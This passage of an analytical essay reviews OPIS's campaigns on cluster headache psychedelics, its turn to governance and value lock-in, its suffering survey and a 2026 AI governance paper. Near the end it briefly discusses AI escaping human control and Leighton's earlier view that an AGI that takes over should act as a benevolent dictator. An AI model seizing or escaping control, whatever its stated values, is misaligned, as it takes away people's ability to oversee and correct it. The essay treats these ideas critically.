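Leighton argued that patients with cluster headache should not have to wait for the randomised trials that regulators normally want before they approve a drug. He pointed to surveys and to the many patients who had independently reported dramatic relief, and thought it "vanishingly improbable" that chance or artefact could explain these reports. He also argued that because the attacks are so devastating, patients should have access to the drugs even if there were doubts about whether they work.

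The first argument is weaker than it looks. People who found relief are more likely to answer a survey about it, which could skew the results even if chance is an unlikely explanation. Most bouts also end on their own, so a patient who takes psilocybin near the end of one may wrongly credit the drug. Stewart and colleagues call the evidence for treatments "very weak" because it comes almost entirely from surveys of this kind.

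The second argument is better, because it requires only that the drug might work, that trying it is reasonably safe and that the alternatives have failed. Leighton notes that experts rank psilocybin mushrooms and LSD as much less harmful than alcohol, but that ranking concerns recreational use, and patients might need treatment for decades. *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* (Czopek, Jończyk and colleagues, 2025) notes that these drugs activate a serotonin receptor linked to heart valve disease, particularly with chronic use.

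Trials have begun to supply the missing evidence. In the first results from a small psilocybin trial, published in late 2022, attacks fell by about 30 percent over three weeks, but there were too few patients for the result to be statistically significant. When patients repeated the treatment six months later, attacks fell by half, a statistically significant reduction. These reductions are useful for someone in such pain, though less dramatic than the survey result, in which 40 percent of users reported complete protection. Czopek and colleagues still call for rigorous randomised trials, and warn that blinding is difficult in this field and that patients' expectations can bias the results.

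In May 2025 OPIS co-authored a case series in the journal *Cephalalgia Reports* on nine cluster headache patients whom Livia Granata had treated with psilocybin, LSD or ketamine at a Zurich pain clinic. Such a series can show that a clinic is able to offer these treatments, but without a comparison group it cannot establish how well they work. Singer brought the cause to a wider public that December by citing the series in a Project Syndicate column, *The Best Treatment for the Most Painful Medical Condition Is Illegal*. He was already a supporter who had signed the 2020 paper, so the column is better evidence of OPIS's reach than of the drugs' effects.

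### One patient in Canada

The campaign's clearest legal success came on 7 June 2024, when Health Canada allowed one cluster headache patient to use psilocybin under its Special Access Program. OPIS describes this as the culmination of its partnership with TheraPsil, a Canadian non-profit. Although small, the result can be verified and gives advocates in other countries a precedent.

Stewart and colleagues doubt that many patients will follow. They found only one Canadian and 16 Swiss patients who had obtained psychedelics this way in 2024, and explain that such schemes typically require proof that at least three approved treatments have failed. Because the psychedelics industry has already spent heavily on legalisation with limited success, Stewart and colleagues would rather fund research, which would leave advocates ready if regulators approve these drugs for mental illness first. This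 is a serious objection to OPIS's approach, though the two kinds of work overlap, since doctors can learn from patients who get permission, as they did in Zurich.

In November 2026, OPIS recommended to an expert panel of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs that inadequately relieved suffering should be central to deciding who is eligible for controlled drugs. It also asked for timely decisions and for permission to take the drugs at home. Home use matters because an attack may be over before a patient can reach a clinic.

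Some patients could get relief without any change in drug law. Stewart and colleagues cite an average delay of more than ten years between first attacks and diagnosis. ClusterFree, the separate initiative that Leighton advises, says only 47 percent of patients in the EU had unrestricted access to standard treatments in 2019. Faster diagnosis and more oxygen at home would be less controversial than psilocybin and might help more people sooner.

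ClusterFree launched on 24 November 2025 with open letters to governments and medical bodies, mainly about easing the restrictions on psychedelics. It also plans to publish research and support patient groups. The Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, incubated the project, and Alfredo Parra leads it. At its launch, ClusterFree was seeking $50,000 to $150,000, partly to hire a second person. Even with a staff of one, it can give cluster headache its full attention, which OPIS no longer can because its stated priority is governance.

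## The case for changing how governments decide

In December 2022, Leighton wrote on the EA Forum that OPIS was changing its emphasis. He called morphine and cluster headaches "relatively narrow cause areas" that people had understandably come to associate with OPIS. He thought the organisation could do far more in the long term by working on the principles of governance, so that every major cause of intense suffering would receive attention. He also wanted it to promote ways of preventing a totalitarian system from becoming permanent.

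When OPIS held its morphine panel in 2018, it already hoped for rational, evidence-based decisions that focused on suffering, according to its self-description in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018). Leighton put ethical governance last of four lines of work in the 2020 appeal, but he put it first in 2022.

Leighton thought the old and new work were more closely related than they looked, because both begin by asking what people need, as mediators do in a conflict. The connection is real but loose, since one could say the same of almost any social policy. His main reason for the change was concern about the distant future.

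### The argument from lock-in

Leighton addressed his essay to longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Many of them work to prevent human extinction. Leighton did not object to that, since most disasters that could kill everyone would also cause terrible suffering. But he worried more than they did about futures in which humanity survives under a cruel regime. He thought a totalitarian government could plausibly use AI to entrench itself in Russia, China or even the United States. The result would be value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed in institutions or technology for a very long time.

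Leighton argued that lock-in could come soon and that even a partial one would be hard to escape, so better values need to be in place beforehand. He thought the main ones were already known. Extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, and people have needs that must be met for their lives to feel worthwhile. Deliberately causing harm offends strong moral intuitions even when the aim is good, and cooperation usually serves everyone better than confrontation. He saw little risk in starting to entrench these principles now.

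One way to do so is to act on them. If societies routinely give dying patients morphine and stop abusing animals, compassion becomes normal and may be harder for later rulers to discard. Leighton believes people already have the technical means to relieve most kinds of suffering, with wild animal suffering the big exception. He added that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks, might one day learn its values from how people behave. How people treat humans and animals today could then have an enormous effect, though he did not call this the most likely scenario.

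This step matters most for OPIS because it would make the pain campaigns part of the long-term plan, but it has the least evidence behind it. Rich countries with good palliative care still have factory farms, so compassion towards one group does not automatically spread to another.

Good values in one country would not be enough either, because rivals can push even a well-meaning government into an arms race. Leighton took this problem from the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger. If power is widely scattered, catastrophes become more likely, and if it is highly concentrated, the world may end up with a dictator. Leighton wanted a system that gives all the major players lasting reasons to cooperate. He did not claim to know how to design one, and proposed collecting the best available ideas.

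### MacAskill's case for waiting

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that values locked in a century ago would have been wrong about many things, and that those of any other time or place would also be terrible in many respects. He would rather keep the future open while people go on thinking about ethics, for centuries if necessary. He also warns that anyone who tries to lock in values through an AGI may lose control of it, and that rivals who fear someone else will do so first may neglect safety or use force. If everyone knew that lock-in was ruled out, they would have less reason to race.

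Leighton replied that the world may not have centuries, and that if people are going to lose control of an AGI anyway, it had better have decent values by then. He also asked how anyone could ensure compassionate government without some kind of lock-in. MacAskill considers it unsettled which beings matter morally. This puzzled Leighton, who thinks any being that can suffer deserves concern, including an artificial one.

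He is probably right that nobody can count on a long delay. But urgency doesn't make a set of values correct, and a confident reformer in 1922 could have used the same argument. Leighton's answer about moral status also leaves open which insects or computer programs can suffer. His principles can also conflict. MacAskill could accept all of them and still want a vast, mostly happy civilisation with some agony in it, while Leighton thinks no amount of bliss can justify that agony. Entrenching the principles would mean settling this dispute for everyone who comes later. Nor does Leighton answer the point that a movement openly trying to entrench its values gives its opponents a reason to entrench theirs first.

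The two men agree more on what to do now. MacAskill recommends spreading general principles such as the Golden Rule, because they stay relevant as circumstances change. Leighton agrees, provided the rule covers all sentient beings and puts the most urgent needs first.

### A missing film and a peace webinar

Leighton planned a report with concrete recommendations and a full-length film, which he called essential to the project. He asked for donations and for people who could give time regularly. The essay was fairly popular, with 117 points from readers' votes, though the EA Forum's page on the *Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering* shows only five comments on it.

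OPIS does not appear to have made the film. According to *World Governance Approaches to Suffering*, it was working on a guide to compassionate governance by late 2023. In the 2024 appeal, Leighton mentioned the guide but no film. The reason isn't public, but a feature film would have been a large undertaking for OPIS.

OPIS applied its ideas early on to the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Leighton wrote an essay on a peaceful future for Israel and Palestine, and on 17 January 2024 OPIS hosted a webinar with four Israeli and Palestinian peace-builders. One was Maoz Inon, an Israeli whose parents Hamas had killed in the attack, according to OPIS's *Promoting compassionate governance*. OPIS's general position is that peacemakers should explicitly address the suffering and concrete needs of everyone involved. There is no sign that the essay or the webinar affected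 the war. In his appeal that autumn, Leighton claimed only, and fairly, that OPIS had "amplified and joined voices" for peace.

### Counting suffering

A government that wants to prioritise the worst suffering has to know where that suffering occurs. In September 2024 OPIS launched the anonymous online survey that IAHPC helped to publicise, and aimed to reach 5,000 to 10,000 people by the end of the year. Leighton told Ramsey, in *Participants Sought for Wide-Ranging Survey on Global Suffering*, that he hoped to raise awareness and point to better policies. OPIS recruited mainly by email and social media, including patient groups and Reddit. It kept the survey open until March 2025 and received 485 responses, less than a tenth of the 5,000 it had sought at minimum.

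Respondents rated their current suffering from 0 to 10. They then chose up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering, from a list of more than 110, and estimated how long each had kept them at various levels of suffering during a year. OPIS used these answers to calculate Days Lived with Extreme Suffering, Leighton's measure of time spent at levels of 9 and above.

The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headache reported an average of 112 such days a year. If that held for all patients, the world total would be about 500 million days, more than a hundred times the estimate of about 3 million by Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues. The lower figure covers only the pain of the attacks, while the survey also included fear and distress between them. But Leighton accepts that most respondents overestimated. By his rough calculation, untreated patients with three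 hours of severe attacks a day during their bouts would spend about 17 days a year in extreme suffering. Many respondents probably applied the rating for their worst hours to whole weeks.

Other results were surprising but rest on very few people. Thirteen respondents with severe tinnitus, a constant ringing in the ears, reported an average of 119 days of extreme suffering a year, and nine who answered about loneliness reported 90. The average for depression was 25, based on 72 usable answers. Because OPIS sought out patient groups and asked about people's worst experiences, these figures describe bad cases and are a poor guide to typical ones. The survey also missed the suffering of people dying of cancer without morphine, the problem OPIS began with.

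The answers about life satisfaction better support Leighton's case for new measures. Current cluster headache patients rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for all respondents, despite the pain of their attacks. A health ministry that looked only at life satisfaction could overlook them. But many of these patients came from supportive online communities, which may have raised their scores.

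OPIS did not call the survey a pilot until it published the results, but it was open about the survey's faults. In a note thanking respondents on the Clusterbusters patient forum, Leighton said he planned to submit a reworked version to a journal and to argue for a larger survey. The next survey would ask about shorter periods, such as a typical day or the past week, so that people would have less to add up.

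### The guide and its proposals

OPIS published *Compassionate Governance: A Strategic Guide to Preventing and Alleviating Global Suffering* in June 2025. Much of it collects other people's thinking on subjects from game theory to conflict resolution, including excerpts from 80,000 Hours interviews. It proposes a long list of policies to prevent the suffering of humans, animals and possibly machines.

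OPIS's main proposals for government are about procedure. It wants wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study an issue and recommend what to do. It expects these assemblies to decide more openly, on better evidence and with less attention to party platforms. It also wants countries to give up first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority, and to make more use of "open-source government".

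These reforms might improve decisions without making them more compassionate in Leighton's sense. Members of an assembly could listen carefully to all the evidence and still prefer cheap meat. OPIS is aware of the problem and says it works to ensure that assemblies represent "all suffering beings". But someone would have to speak for the animals, and the human members would still decide how much weight to give them. The proposals also fit MacAskill's position better than Leighton's essay did, because a later assembly can reverse an earlier one's decision, whereas lock-in is meant to be irreversible.

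For the launch webinar, OPIS invited Tobias Leenaert of the food organisation ProVeg, Suleiman Khatib of the peace group Combatants for Peace, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The choice of speakers shows how wide a range of issues OPIS was trying to address. The guide seems to have attracted no substantial reviews, and no government is known to have acted on it.

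### AI in the 2026 work

In the 2022 essay, AI was one route to lock-in. It later became the subject of a separate paper, which Leighton and David Veldran (2026) announced in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. They describe three ways AI could cause large-scale suffering. People could misuse it for repression or more intensive factory farming. It could escape human control and pursue aims that nobody wanted. Or it could escape control while following the values people actually have.

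They think others have overlooked the last of these. An AI that faithfully adopted present values might spread factory farming, increase wild animal suffering or protect current practices from later reform. They ask policymakers and developers to prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep the systems under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. Regulators could require these assessments by law, but they would need a more reliable measure of suffering than OPIS's survey produced.

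Leighton wrote in 2022 that if an AGI did take over, it should resemble a compassionate and benevolent dictator, but OPIS now stresses keeping control of AI. Leighton and Veldran also list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers, the outcome critics say a suffering-focused ethic recommends.

OPIS is not alone in this field. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* makes a similar complaint, that people who work on AI policy have paid comparatively little attention to suffering. This makes Leighton's concern look less eccentric, but OPIS, as a small organisation, now has to show what it can add.

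### Comparing the three answers

Leighton has proposed three kinds of work for OPIS: spreading an ethic, campaigning against specific kinds of pain, and changing how governments decide. Outsiders can check the results of the pain campaigns most easily, such as whether Health Canada lets a patient use psilocybin, though even in Burkina Faso nobody has published the number of patients spared pain. To show that people's values had changed, OPIS would need opinion surveys from before and after its work, and it does not seem to have any. New laws and official statistics are public, but it is hard to show that one small group caused them. The clearest sign of the governance work's influence so far is that Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues used Leighton's measure of extreme suffering. But Parra-Hinojosa and Leighton are both involved in ClusterFree, so the idea has not yet spread far.

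Work on governance and ethics could benefit far more beings than morphine campaigns. Tens of millions of people need morphine, but OPIS regards factory farming as the greatest moral catastrophe of our times in terms of scale, and a lasting change in values could also protect beings who do not exist yet. Whether that advantage matters depends on the chance of success. In Leighton's 2018 model, an average morphine campaign reached 1,250 patients for $50,000. If better governance would spare a billion beings from intense suffering, a project with the same budget and slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about would help as many on average. If the chance were one in a billion, the average would fall to one. Nobody can tell these two chances apart, and Leighton admitted in 2022 that it was difficult to estimate the project's impact.

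Leighton found hope in MacAskill's description of the British antislavery movement as a historical accident, and suggested that a worldwide movement for compassionate governance might be another. But one such accident doesn't make it likely that a particular organisation will cause another, and people remember the abolitionists because they won. OPIS's record since 2022 is discouraging, with no film and a survey far below its target. It had better odds in Burkina Faso, where doctors had asked for its help and one ministry could order the morphine. OPIS might improve its odds in governance by working through a body that already has access to decision-makers. Its partner Missions Publiques designs citizens' assemblies, including for the European Commission, and could put animal suffering on an agenda far more easily than OPIS could alone.

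The evidence is mixed on whether narrow campaigns help the wider message. An early version of the EA Forum's entry on OPIS described a broad mission to prevent human and non-human suffering. By March 2022, editors had rewritten it to say that OPIS had mostly campaigned for access to medication. The change supports Leighton's worry that the campaigns had come to define OPIS, although the new description was accurate.

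OPIS's work on pain has brought it attention that its work on governance has not. Peter Singer wrote about cluster headaches, and in August 2022 the Swiss daily *20 Minutes* ran a front-page story about a man with SUNCT, another agonising headache disorder, whom OPIS had supported. Patient groups also supplied many of the survey's respondents. Leighton still uses the older cause to introduce the newer one. The summary of his July 2026 magazine article on governance begins with "morphine denied to dying patients" before turning to autonomous weapons. But nobody has shown that people who come to OPIS because of one disease go on to adopt its ethic, and the donor who wanted to fund only pain relief in humans did not adopt it.
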